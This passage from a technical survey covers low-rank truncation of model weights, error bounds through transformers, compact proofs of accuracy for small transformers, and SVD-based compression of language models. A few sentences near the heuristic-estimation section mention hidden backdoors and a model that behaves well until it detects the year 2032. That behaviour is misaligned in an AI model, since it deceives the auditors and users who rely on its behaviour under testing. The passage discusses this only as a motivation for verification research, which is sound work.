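Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, found the same pattern as in the two-mode example in a full-scale Mamba-2 model. In the typical attention-like head, one direction held 87% to 93% of the state's squared size. But that direction mostly held a running average of what the head had written, and the output depended on roughly ten times as many directions. They adapted balanced truncation by estimating the Gramians from sample text, and tested the result by experiment because no bound applies.

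When the state was cut to a quarter of its size, giving every layer the same rank preserved only 5% of the models' ability to recall five-digit numbers from earlier in the text. Dividing the same total rank according to each layer's Hankel values preserved 77%, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 7%. Shang and colleagues report that two allocations can differ by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. An auditor who checked only perplexity could therefore miss the loss of a specific ability.

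### Through a transformer

In a transformer, the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem applies to each weight matrix separately. To bound the whole model's error, a researcher has to follow the error from each matrix through all the later computations, usually with Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs, and for a matrix it equals the largest singular value, σ₁.

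Truncating a head's QK matrix to rank k changes the attention score for a pair of positions by at most σ_{k+1}, the largest discarded singular value, times the product of the two vectors' lengths, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Because the vectors are long, this change can be large even when σ_{k+1} is small. In a hypothetical model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads, normalised vectors have length 64, so a discarded singular value of only 0.01 can change a score by as much as 0.01 × 64 × 64/√128, or about 3.6.

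Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, changing the difference between two scores by δ changes the ratio of their attention weights by a factor of e^δ. For δ = 0.1, the ratio changes by about 11%. For δ = 4, it changes by a factor of 55, so a head that gave one of two positions 88% of its attention could end up giving it 12%.

*LAWS* (2026), a proposal for reusing neural networks' earlier computations, includes the standard result that softmax attention weights change by at most half as much as the scores, with both absolute changes measured as vector lengths. This bound is informative when the score errors are small, but becomes uninformative once they reach a few units, because the attention weights can't change by more than about 1.4 in length.

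The larger difficulty is that a score multiplies two activity vectors together, so the same relative error in a vector changes the score more when the vectors are long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so existing bounds assume inputs of limited size. This is a mild assumption for a real model, which has a finite vocabulary. Under this assumption, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that the constant for n tokens is at most √n times a fixed number, and that it can grow this fast for texts of reasonable length. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 can therefore make the worst-case error ten times larger.

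Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by √(variance + ε), and then applies a learned scale and shift. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When the variance is small, the division enlarges differences. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and no learned scale, the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) become about (0.30, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.30), so the distance between them grows by a factor of about 300. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a Lipschitz constant for layer normalisation that grows as 1/√ε. For a vector whose entries have a standard deviation of about 10, layer normalisation would shrink small errors about tenfold, so the worst case can be thousands of times worse than a typical one.

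MLP layers are the easiest part to bound. Truncating the first matrix to rank k causes an error of at most σ_{k+1} times the input's length. ReLU doesn't enlarge this error, because its slope is at most 1, and GELU, a smooth alternative common in transformers, enlarges it by a factor of at most about 1.13. The second matrix can multiply the error by up to its own σ₁, and truncating that matrix adds a further error.

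**Layers in sequence.** Let e_l be the largest error that truncation introduces in layer l, and L_l the layer's Lipschitz constant. The total error d_l after layer l obeys the same kind of inequality as in the recurrent network:

d_l ≤ e_l + L_l d_{l−1}

An error in an early layer is therefore multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers. Because a layer adds its output to the residual stream, its constant can easily exceed 1. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that a block that copied its input would double every difference between inputs. Across GPT-3's 96 layers, with two such additions each, differences would grow by a factor of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

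Newhouse and colleagues tried to train transformers with small Lipschitz constants. They limited the singular values of the weights, replaced the residual addition with a weighted average, rescaled the attention scores and removed layer normalisation. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, against 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the calculated upper bound on the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

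That number reflects the method of calculation more than the model. The error would reach the limit only if, on leaving each layer, it pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer enlarges most. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry in the model's activity exceeded 160, so the model was far from the worst case. But this measurement doesn't rule out a rare input on which the errors line up. If truncation changes every token's final score by at most δ, the top-ranked token is certain to stay on top only when it leads by more than 2δ, so a usable limit has to be less than half that lead. For a large model, multiplying general constants won't give a limit that small, and a proof has to use more detailed facts about the particular weights.

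### Functions that need high-rank heads

The theorems so far bound the error that truncation can cause. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) instead proved a limit on what low-rank attention heads can do at all.

Their example is the task of finding the nearest neighbour. The input is a set of points on a sphere in d dimensions and a query point y, and the output should be the point closest to y. For points of length 1,

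‖x_i − y‖² = 2 − 2 x_iᵀy

so the closest point has the largest inner product with y. One attention head can do this if its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity and its OV matrix is the identity. The softmax then gives nearly all of the attention to the highest score, and the head copies that point. This works for any number of points.

All d singular values of that QK matrix are equal, so there are no weak modes to discard. Suppose d = 512 and we keep 64 modes, the model and head dimensions of the original transformer. The head now compares points by 64 of their 512 coordinates. For two random points, it gives the closer one the higher score only about 62% of the time.

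Amsel and colleagues proved that adding heads, each looking at different coordinates, is an inefficient way to make up for low rank, even with only two points to choose from. For a fixed error ε and large d, the number of rank-r heads must grow at least as fast as (d/r)^{1/ε}, up to constants. For very small errors, it must grow exponentially with d unless r is close to d. The proof allows each head to compute its attention weights by any rule that depends on the points only through r numbers per point, so the limit comes from rank, not from the softmax or a poor choice of modes.

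The result is for a single attention layer. With a second, non-linear layer, the number of heads needed fell to a polynomial in d when the set of points was small, but Amsel and colleagues conjecture that long inputs still require full rank. In their experiments with standard multi-layer transformers, full-rank models learned the task easily and low-rank ones struggled. Even two half-rank heads did much worse than one full-rank head.

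The theorem shows that not every function a head might compute can be reduced to a small set of modes. It doesn't show that truncating a particular trained head will break it, because the nearest-neighbour task treats every direction alike, while a head in a language model may need to compare only a few features. The result matters most for heads that search the text for a close match to the current token, since their task resembles the one in the proof.

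### Which guarantees reach a trained transformer

| Result | What it limits | Main assumptions | Does a trained transformer meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckart-Young-Mirsky | Output error of one matrix, relative to the input's length | None | Yes, for each weight matrix separately |
| Error growth in a recurrent network | Difference between the full and truncated states after t steps | One recurrent matrix, φ with slope at most 1; also L < 1 for a limit that holds for all time | No, but the same argument works across layers, with a different factor for each |
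| Thibeault and colleagues | Error in the reduced variables' rate of change at one state | Smooth dynamics in continuous time, with interactions through one weight matrix | No |
| Balanced truncation | Output error over a whole sequence | Stable linear system with fixed weights | No, because attention is non-linear and depends on the input |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | Output error of the whole model | Inputs of limited size, ε above zero in the normalisation | Usually, but the limit is far too large to be useful |
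| Amsel and colleagues | Accuracy of low-rank heads on nearest-neighbour search | One attention layer, random points on a sphere | No, because it has many layers and a different task |

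## Using truncated weights in a proof about a transformer

Basing a proof about a transformer on a low-rank interpretation of its weights can tighten the guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their transformers were small enough to run on every possible input, so they could compare the accuracy each proof certified with the model's true accuracy.

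### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The models take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, about 8,300 weights, and no MLP or layer normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

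The input affects the output by three routes: the head's QK matrix, its OV matrix, and a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. In the QK route, only attention from the last position matters. Gross and colleagues multiplied each route's matrices by the matrices that encode and decode numbers, so that rows and columns stand for numbers instead of directions in the residual stream. They also separated the effects of a number's value and its position. The value part of the QK route is a 64-by-64 matrix, and each entry, divided by √32, is the attention score from one number in the last position to another number.

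This matrix is nearly rank one. Its first singular value averages about 7,800 and its second about 13. The first mode has almost the same value for all 64 possible last numbers, so the score hardly depends on the last number. It rises steadily with the number being attended to. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the score, so the head attends to each number about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much as to the number one below it. The head then copies the number it attends to, though unreliably for numbers below about 7. The direct path and the position parts are small.

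The first mode also suggests where the model might fail. If the input is three 62s and one 63, the 63 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If a model with the same slope read twenty numbers, a single 63 among nineteen 62s would get 15% of the attention, and the model would probably answer 62. Random testing would almost never include such an input.

### Proof as worst-case ablation

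Researchers usually test whether a part of a network matters by replacing it with zeros or an average. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the QK route to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that the part rarely matters, but the experiment tests only one replacement.

A proof has to allow for much worse. Gross and colleagues describe it as a pessimal ablation, which sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt the model most, within limits that the proof has established. An input counts as correct only if the model would still get it right. (The adversarial ablations in some methods for training rank-one components search for a harmful setting, but don't prove that there is no worse one.)

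Suppose the truncated QK matrix gives 50 a score 1.24 higher than 49. If the discarded modes can change that difference by at most 0.33, then 50 still leads by at least 0.91 and gets at least 2.5 times as much attention. If we can only show that they change it by at most 2, the proof can't rule out that 49 gets more attention, and it may have to count the input as a failure even if the model answers correctly.

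Each proof combines a theorem about every model of this architecture with a computation on one model's weights to give a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation it takes. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, while the trivial lower bound of 0% requires no computation.

Their cubic proof lies in between. Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can cover many inputs by checking a few simplified ones. To cover (50, 12, 31, 7), for example, it checks (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7), with the position effects set to their worst-case values. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fifth power, and comes to 2²⁵. The cubic proof proves that accuracy is at least 95.3%, and it involves no truncation.

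To make the proofs even shorter, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking numbers three at a time. The resulting sub-cubic proofs assume the worst case separately for quantities that vary together, and they leave uncovered many inputs in which the largest number is only slightly larger than the second largest. Some also truncate the QK route or the direct path.

### How much truncated weights could certify

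| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy, averaged over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic, no truncation | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Low-rank QK, better error handling | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank QK, SVD bounds only | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path, better error handling | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank direct path, SVD bounds only | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

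An appendix to the paper gives slightly different averages for two of these rows, 0.661 for low-rank QK and 0.632 for the low-rank direct path, both computed with better error handling. The differences don't affect the comparison.

"Better error handling" refers to two pieces of algebra. One deals with quantities that share a variable. Suppose f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while g is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minima gives −10. Moving the average of f at each y into g before taking the minima gives the correct minimum, 0. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof in the third row certifies only 0.349.

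The other method applies to a product of two matrices AB, where the proof needs a bound on how much two entries in the same row can differ. For each row r of A, it sums over k the product of |A_rk| and the largest difference within row k of B, and it takes the largest of these sums across rows. This uses the individual entries, whereas an SVD bound reduces the whole matrix to one number.

The last row of the table shows how much that can matter. A certified accuracy of 0.0000034 corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the direct path has little effect on the real model. The certified accuracy is probably so low because a singular value limits the output for every input vector of a given length, including blends of all 64 numbers, which never occur. A 64-by-64 matrix whose entries are all 2.5 or −2.5 can have a singular value of 160, although no two of its entries differ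 by more than 5. The head's copying gives the right answer an average lead of only about 22 over a wrong one, so a loose enough limit on the direct path cancels that lead.

A low certified accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a poor explanation. The two low-rank QK rows are based on the same interpretation of the same models, but the certified accuracy in one is more than twice that in the other.

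Truncating the QK matrix lowered accuracy only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.675, but it didn't shorten the proof. In principle, truncation removes a computation that grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV route, though, so the total computation still grows that way. They think they found none partly because they don't understand how the OV matrices carry out the copying.

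The cubic proof also certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for models that read 5, 10 and 20 numbers. It ran in under two minutes, while checking every input of length 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. With low-rank QK and better error handling, the average certified accuracy for models that read 20 numbers was 54.7%.

None of these figures would support a claim that a model never fails. A bound of 0.675 leaves nearly a third of inputs undecided, though the model may well get almost all of them right. However, the proofs divide the inputs into groups and show that the model is correct on every input in some groups. A safety claim about a particular set of inputs depends more on whether the set falls within those groups than on the overall percentage.

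### Small errors that multiply

With only 64 numbers, multiplying out the QK route is easy and shows how large the truncation error is. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the product would have ten billion entries per head. To stay short for large models, a proof therefore has to work with the factors. Here the factors are the head's matrices Q and K and two matrices that encode the numbers.

Gross and colleagues removed the strongest parts of each factor (two from each encoding matrix and one each from Q and K) and accounted for them exactly. This left the product of four weak remainders, which affects attention by changing the difference between two scores in the same row. In the model they examined most closely, the largest change was 1.85 before dividing by √32, or 0.33 afterwards. That is about a quarter of the score gap between neighbouring numbers, so the error is nearly harmless.

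The limit they could prove depended heavily on how much they multiplied out first. The last column below converts each limit into the lead it could cancel, in whole numbers:

| How they limited the error | Largest change in a score difference, before scaling | Lead it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders and read off the answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
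| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |
| Use row differences after multiplying out some factors | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Use row differences without multiplying out any factors | 97 | 14 |

The third row is the simplest example of the problem. The four remainders have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. The limit on the error is their product, about 30, times a factor of √2 for comparing two scores. As with the Lipschitz constants of successive layers, the error reaches this limit only if the strongest directions all line up. The remainders look like noise, and the actual error shows that these directions don't line up. But Gross and colleagues know of no way to prove this without multiplying the matrices, which they were trying to avoid.

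Gross and colleagues call the resulting performance bound trivial in the main text, but their table lists a certified accuracy of 0.316 for the fastest treatment of the QK factors. Although an error at the limit of 97 could cancel a lead of 14 by the largest number, the task includes many easy cases. In about 40% of inputs, every other number is at least 14 below the largest, and a proof can still certify many of these. For deeper networks, the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers.

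Slides from a talk, published by the Topos Institute (2024), list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible ways to deal with this noise. Fine-tuning might shrink the remainders, but the proof would then apply only to the fine-tuned model.

### Tighter bounds for matrices closer to rank one

The 151 models differ in how close their QK matrices are to rank one. The ratio of the first singular value to the second averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. When proofs used a rank-one approximation, models with higher ratios had tighter bounds. The trend was clearest when the proof bounded the remainder by its largest singular value. In that case, the certified share of true accuracy was about two percentage points higher for every increase of 100 in the ratio, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models. For longer inputs and a larger vocabulary, it accounted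 for 22% to 42% of the variation.

Because this comparison holds proof length fixed, it is decent evidence that a more faithful low-rank description gives a better guarantee. Pooling proofs of different lengths would be a mistake. Shorter proofs rely on more understanding of the model but certify less, so pooling would make understanding seem to weaken the guarantee. The evidence also covers only matrices close to rank one, and the trend may not extend to a head whose second mode is a third as strong as its first.

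### Estimates in place of bounds

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks because a proof must allow for every possible interaction between parts, including incidental ones. Proving that such interactions have no harmful pattern is often infeasible. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it would be strange if they weren't.

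The proposed alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess by assuming that there is no pattern except where someone has pointed one out. For example, if a hundred errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, whereas the worst-case bound is 1. The approach builds on Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which notes that such arguments often give reasonable estimates but have no accepted formal framework.

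*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applied the idea to the same kind of model. Wu's method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The Alignment Research Center reports that the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. The comparison is slightly uneven because Wu estimated the average probability the model gives to the correct answer rather than its accuracy, and only for inputs without repeated numbers.

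The Center also proposes scoring such explanations with a method called surprise accounting. The score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once it is known. One example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, takes one bit and lowers the total to about 107. Stating that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23. For truncated weights, a score like this could help show whether the discarded modes contain a pattern worth describing.

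The approach gives up certainty. A heuristic explanation is defeasible, which means its conclusion can change when someone finds more structure. Christiano and colleagues also describe cases where cherry-picked arguments keep an estimate from becoming reasonable. This is a serious weakness if the concern is a hidden backdoor, because a backdoor is a pattern that nobody has pointed out. The Center hopes to address this by fitting the explanation while the model trains, which would not help an auditor who receives only the finished model.

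A check by Gross and colleagues shows that the default assumption can fail even when nobody has hidden anything. They replaced the entries of the four QK remainders with random numbers drawn from the same distributions. The largest change in a score difference then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, but with the real remainders it was 1.85. Treating the remainders as random would have given a far closer estimate than the bound of 97, but one still nearly a third too low. Gross and colleagues suggest that the errors are larger for large numbers, where training penalises them less.

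### MLP layers and larger models

The model in the case study had no MLP layers, so each route through it was a product of matrices, apart from the attention weights. An MLP applies a non-linear function, so a route through it can't be written as a matrix product and analyzed with an SVD. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, therefore looked for a different kind of compression. They studied one-layer transformers that compute the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The attention weights were fixed at ½, and the MLP had 512 ReLU neurons.

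In the model they analysed in detail, most neurons respond to a single frequency k. A neuron's input follows a cosine wave in a + b with some phase φ, and its effect on each candidate answer c follows a cosine wave with phase 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of phases. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, and combining several frequencies helps separate it from the other answers.

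The weights also give an upper bound on the error. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an approximation to the area under a curve. The curve's slope is at most 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues computed this bound without running the model on every pair of numbers. For the four main frequencies, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, far above the actual error of 3% to 5%. They bounded only the MLP's error and did not use it to derive a bound on the model's accuracy.

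They repeated the analysis on 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. For most frequencies in these models, the actual errors were below 10%. For those frequencies, the median limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% from a method that ignored the integral.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. The tighter the bound and the less computation the proof needs, the better the explanation scores. Gross and colleagues had suggested a similar use, but left open whether the approach would scale to large models.

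Work on heuristic estimates has moved towards rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers how to estimate the chance that a model produces a catastrophic output. Random sampling would need about a billion samples to find a failure with probability one in a billion. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, instead estimates properties of a network by tracking how each stage processes a whole distribution of activations. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, reports tests of methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on language models with one to four layers. He argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its outputs. Rare failures matter because a distribution shift can make them common, as with a model that behaves well until it detects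 that the year is 2032.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates of a network's average output that were more accurate than sampling, without running the network. The result applies to wide MLPs with random weights, which lack the structure that training creates. Yip and colleagues analysed the largest network in the two studies that produced formal bounds, and it has roughly 200,000 weights in a single layer.

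## What truncation removes from a trained transformer

The largest-of-four models were easy to summarise because their QK matrices were nearly rank one. Weight matrices in larger transformers are rarely so close to rank one, and the known bounds on the error from truncating them are too loose to use. Most of the evidence therefore comes from truncating trained models and running them.

### Full-rank weights and low-dimensional activity

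Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, compared the weights with the layers' inputs and outputs in DeiT-B, an image classifier with 12 blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. They ran a standard set of 50,000 images through it and counted the dimensions needed to retain 90% of the total variance (for the weights, 90% of the sum of the squared singular values). The weights were nearly full rank, while the outputs needed a smaller share of their dimensions than either the weights or the inputs. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* describes the same mismatch in language models and finds that some types of layer tolerate truncation better than others.

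Gradient descent is one reason for the mismatch. Each training example changes a weight matrix W by a multiple of g xᵀ, where x is the input to W and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. If the inputs vary mostly along a few hundred directions, training mostly changes what W does to those directions, and the random starting weights remain in the other directions. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same factor, weakens the leftover modes but doesn't reduce their number.

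Yu and Wu therefore chose directions from the outputs. They replace a layer's weight matrix W with U_k U_kᵀ W, where the columns of U_k are the k strongest principal directions of the layer's output. This is the matrix that Krause and colleagues built from operative dimensions, except that Yu and Wu subtract the average output first. After fine-tuning on 2,000 unlabelled images, a DeiT-B with a third fewer parameters lost only 0.23% accuracy.

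How far a transformer can be compressed also depends on its data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that attention matrices are compressible when the inputs are low-rank and incompressible when they are high-rank, as text and images typically are. In a deep model, the non-linearities, residual additions and normalisation gradually raise the rank of the activity, so early layers are often easier to approximate than late ones. Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, could run with 81% less memory and no loss of accuracy. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), training determined how many modes each matrix kept. Training removed the most modes from early layers and from the query and key matrices (the factors of the QK matrix), and left the MLP matrices largely intact.

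### Weak modes that carry learned information

If the weak modes were only leftover noise, removing them would be fairly safe. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this by comparing trained weights with random ones. Take an m-by-n matrix of independent random entries with variance s², where m is no larger than n. When the matrix is large, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts nearly all of its singular values between

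s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

If a large matrix has n columns and independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values fall in a range that depends on its shape. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, a common shape in MLP layers, it runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n, so a random matrix of this shape has no very weak modes. A singular value outside the range is a sign that training has changed the corresponding mode.

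Staats and colleagues examined the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the range expected for a random matrix, while the singular values of the matrices that write each head's output back to the residual stream were mostly within that range. Several MLP matrices had singular values both above and below it.

They then checked whether each mode's input direction matched a principal direction of the layer's activity. In one BERT MLP matrix, modes at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have an overlap of only about 0.12 with its best match. In Pythia, the strong modes aligned with the activity within the first 1,000 training updates, but the weakest MLP modes did so only late in training.

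To see whether the model relied on these modes, they divided each Pythia matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Perplexity rose most when they removed the strongest tenth. But in the MLP matrices, removing the weakest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. As in the two-mode example, a weak mode can contribute more to the output than a stronger one if enough of the input lies along it.

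Modes inside the random range may matter too. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. It reached 44% accuracy, compared with 53% for an ordinary network. Removing the weakest 20% of modes clearly hurt this classifier but barely affected the ordinary network. The classifier had presumably come to depend on its particular random weights, as Schuessler and colleagues' recurrent networks did.

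### Truncation that improves answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, seemed to find the opposite. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), truncates one matrix in one layer, searching for the matrix, layer and rank that score best on a validation set. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, answered 13.1% of questions correctly on CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, and 24.0% after the best truncation, without further training. The largest gains came from truncating MLP matrices in later layers, while truncating early MLP matrices made performance worse.

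The newly correct answers were mostly about facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. The full model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak modes instead, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied where the common words come from. They trained a two-layer transformer to copy a token from earlier in the text, but a fixed noise token replaced the correct one in about half the training examples. The attention layers learned to find the correct token, and the second MLP layer learned to predict the noise token. The full model predicted the noise token about half the time, matching its training data. With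 the second MLP layer removed, it gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98.

Truncating MLP weights has a similar effect in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08, while the truncated model gives them 0.03 and 0.30. But "the" was a reasonable next word, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain". The full model also produced "Spain" when the prompt ended in "the country of".

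The benefit can disappear when the model has more context. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy (in per cent) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one or eight worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | One example, full | One example, truncated | Eight examples, full | Eight examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
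| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

These findings are compatible with those of Staats and colleagues. The weak modes of a late MLP matrix carry learned information, including which common word tends to come next. This information helps with ordinary text but interferes on tests where the next word must be a name. When Sharma and colleagues truncated an MLP input matrix in GPT-J, the model's perplexity on its own training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0, so the discarded modes had helped it predict that text. The results also differ because LASER searches many possible truncations and reports the best, while Staats and colleagues removed modes from every matrix of a type.

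Another explanation, from Staats and colleagues, is that weak modes become important during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the weakest tenth of the modes before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. The comparison isn't quite even, because fine-tuning can compensate for modes removed beforehand, but it does show that a fine-tuned model can depend heavily on its weakest modes. The conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that, after fine-tuning, the weakest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

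The higher score is a problem for anyone trying to explain GPT-J, because an explanation based on the truncated weights would predict that the model gets 24% of these questions right, when it actually gets 13%.

### Choosing modes by their inputs

Most recent methods for compressing language models take account of how much of the input lies along each direction. This is the weighted truncation described with the theorems. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) sets out the standard procedure for a weight matrix W:

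1. Run the original model on some sample text, called calibration data, and collect the inputs to W as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Compute C = XXᵀ, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that C has an inverse.
3. Find a matrix S such that SSᵀ = C.
4. Take the SVD of WS and keep the k strongest modes.
5. Multiply the result by S⁻¹ to get the compressed matrix W′.

The procedure treats each matrix separately, but truncating one layer changes the inputs X to later layers into slightly different inputs X′. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, compared four targets for the truncation, with and without a refinement step. The refinement adjusts all the compressed matrices in a block by gradient descent, so that the block's output matches the original's on the calibration data. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for LLaMA-7B, which scores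 5.68 uncompressed:

| What the truncation tries to match | 80% of parameters | 60% of parameters | 80%, refined | 60%, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights (W′ close to W) | about 20,000 | about 500,000 | 7.35 | 10.93 |
| Outputs for the original inputs (W′X close to WX) | 7.89 | 13.11 | 6.89 | 8.35 |
| Outputs for the changed inputs (W′X′ close to WX′) | 8.22 | 14.87 | 7.28 | 8.54 |
| Original outputs, given the changed inputs (W′X′ close to WX) | 7.68 | 12.19 | 7.08 | 8.52 |

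The percentages refer to parameters, and the rank falls by more. Storing a rank-k version of an m-by-n matrix takes k(m + n) numbers, compared with mn for the original. LLaMA-7B's attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so keeping 80% of the parameters means keeping 1,638 modes, or 40% of them. Keeping 60% of the parameters leaves 1,228 modes.

Plain rank truncation (first row) failed from the earliest layers, whose outputs were almost perpendicular to the original ones. Refinement lowered the truncated model's perplexity from about 20,000 to 7.35, so a refined model can work well even when the truncated weights it started from described the original very badly.

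In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a compressed model performs better when its weights are closer to the originals. Khilar compressed the attention-output matrices of Pythia 1.4B to a quarter of their full rank, choosing the directions jointly across layers. The error in the weights was 37% lower than with SVD-LLM, a common method that weights modes by activity. But the model performed worse, with a perplexity of 159 compared with 50 for SVD-LLM, and 30.3% accuracy compared with 43.5% on a test of commonsense reasoning.

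The error in the layers' outputs explains the result much better. It was about three times as large with the joint method as with SVD-LLM, though the experiment covers only one type of matrix. The joint method treats the directions kept in one layer as if they were the only inputs to the next. But in a transformer, the residual stream brings each layer everything that earlier layers have added, including activity along directions the method discarded.

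Even after weighting, the strongest modes aren't always the best ones to keep. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* compared keeping the largest singular values of Llama-2-7B with letting training choose which to keep. At 80% of the parameters, letting training choose did better on every test, with a gain of 4% on open-ended questions. *Zero Sum SVD* ranks singular values by their estimated effect on the model's loss, arguing that output error at one layer doesn't measure this effect directly.

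These methods also fail when they remove too many parameters. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) reports that OPT-1.3B, a small language model, has a perplexity of 18 after SVD-LLM removes 20% of its parameters and 4,207 after it removes 80%. Adjusting the remaining singular values to compensate lowered these figures to 15 and 1,042. Newer models can also be harder to compress. With 80% of the parameters kept, Sinha and Fleuret's refined method raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by 21% and that of the later LLaMA-3-8B by 54%.

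### Dependence on calibration data

A method that chooses modes by their inputs needs sample inputs, and the compressed model works best on text like the sample. *FLRC* (2025) measured this in Llama-3.2-3B, using SVD-LLM to remove 20% of the parameters:

| Calibration text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 (web text) |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncompressed model) | 7.81 | 11.33 |
| WikiText-2 | 26.95 | 120.92 |
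| C4 | 117.74 | 53.78 |

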